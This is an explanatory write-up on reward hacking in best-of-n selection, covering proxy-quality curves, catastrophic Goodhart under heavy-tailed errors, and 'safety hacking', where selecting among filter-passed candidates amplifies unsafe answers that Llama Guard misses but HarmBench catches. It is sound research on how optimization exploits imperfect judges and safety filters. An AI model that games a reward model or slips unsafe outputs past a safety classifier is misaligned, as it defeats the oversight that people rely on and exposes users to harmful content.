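When ε is small, the function almost always agrees with the weak classifier, but it favors the worse of two solutions when the weak classifier rates them nearly equally. Even a small ε greatly reduced the share of correct winners without noticeably lowering the weak classifier's rating of them. A judge no better than that classifier would have found the winners about as good as before.

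The result shows that correctness can fall sharply without an imperfect judge detecting any change. But it concerns ratings rather than how typical the text was, and nobody would build such a scoring function for ordinary use.

### Why quality can fall

Khalaf and colleagues explain when true quality should decline as n grows. Let r(u) be the average true quality of outputs at score rank u, where 1 is the highest rank. As n grows, the selected output's rank approaches 1, so its quality approaches r(1). If r changes direction at most once, its slopes at the two ends determine how the selected output's quality changes with n.

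| Quality near the lowest scores | Quality near the highest scores | Effect of increasing n |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Quality keeps improving |
| Rising | Falling | Quality improves, then declines |
| Falling | Rising | Quality declines, then improves |
| Falling | Falling | Quality declines from the start |

A curve with several peaks can produce several turning points.

In one example, quality is proportional to u^12·(1−u), scaled so that the best outputs have a quality of 1. Here u is an output's rank under the proxy, from 0 to 1. Quality peaks at u = 12/13, or about 0.92, and falls to zero at the top. A single sample has an average quality of 0.19. Selection raises the average to 0.68 at n = 12, but it falls to 0.27 at n = 100 and 0.03 at n = 1,000. Selection helps at first because the proxy orders outputs correctly over about the lowest 92% of the ranking.

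The decline in quality alone doesn't show that the selected outputs look strange. Quality could fall in the same way whether the outputs near the top were garbled or were confident false answers that read exactly like the good ones at rank 0.92.

To see how real reward models behave, the researchers took a Pythia model's 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts and scored them with small reward models. They used scores from AlpacaRM, a larger reward model, in place of true quality. With some of the small reward models, quality rose and then fell as n grew. With others it fell from the start, and in a few runs it recovered at large n after an early decline. The rise and fall was clearer when the reward model had less training data, or when a quarter of its training labels were wrong. Every run used the same responses, so differences in the sampled text can't explain why quality fell in some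 runs and not in others.

Errors can cause a decline in quality if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as its size grows. Gui and colleagues proved this for best-of-n. Kwa and colleagues consider all outputs that score above a threshold. They prove that if errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, these outputs' mean quality returns to the base model's mean as the threshold rises, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, mean quality instead grows without bound.

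The reward models Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails, which leaves the decline observed by Gao and colleagues unexplained. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason for the decline is that errors and quality aren't independent in practice. They give an example in which quality is standard normal and the proxy is perfect except on outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, where it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2.

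In this example, outputs that score above 1 have a mean quality of 0.74. For outputs that score above 3, roughly the top 5%, the mean is only 0.34, because about 97% of them are middling outputs that the proxy overrates by chance. Middling outputs make up 68% of what the base model writes. Stricter selection therefore makes the winners worse by replacing excellent outputs with middling ones, which are more typical of the base model in quality.

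### Selection after a safety filter

Many systems filter out unsafe candidates before choosing the best of the rest. This should remove the most obvious failures, but some unsafe answers will still get through. Wachi and colleagues show that the selection step can then make those answers more common, a failure they call safety hacking.

The increase in unsafe answers under best-of-n depends on the highest scores that safe and unsafe answers reach. If 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and score above every safe answer, best-of-500 returns one of them at least 99% of the time. The filter's average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk, because a very small group of wrongly accepted answers can make up most of the selected outputs once n is large enough.

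Their theory doesn't require unsafe answers to score higher on average. In a simulation, 39% of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe but passed, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The unsafe answers that passed had lower true value than the safe ones, but the standard deviation of the reward model's errors was five times as large for them. The share of selected answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% at n = 1 to 99.96% at n = 8,192.

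The effect was far smaller with real language models. The researchers sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and used a reward model to select one of the responses that passed. A separate classifier from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, then checked whether the selected response was unsafe. The table leaves out cases where the filter rejected every response.

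| Reward model | Unsafe winners at n = 1 | Unsafe winners at n = 256 | No safe candidate available at n = 256 | Unsafe candidate outscored a safe one at n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

Selection with Beaver made unsafe answers more common, while selection with Skywork made them rarer. Both reward models ranked the same candidates, so the difference comes entirely from their rankings. A larger n doesn't necessarily lead to more exploits, even when many are available.

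The unsafe answers were also common enough to find without a large search. With a single sample, 9.1% of the accepted answers were already unsafe, which fits the claim that the exploits best-of-n selects are mostly ones the base model produces fairly often.

The experiment also shows that one detector can miss an exploit that another catches. Llama Guard rated each of these answers safe, with a score of at least 0.95, but the HarmBench classifier labeled them unsafe. Neither classifier measures whether an answer looks odd or is atypical for Qwen. One could test this by comparing the unsafe winners with ordinary accepted responses to the same prompts, using surprisal, length and blinded readers' judgments.
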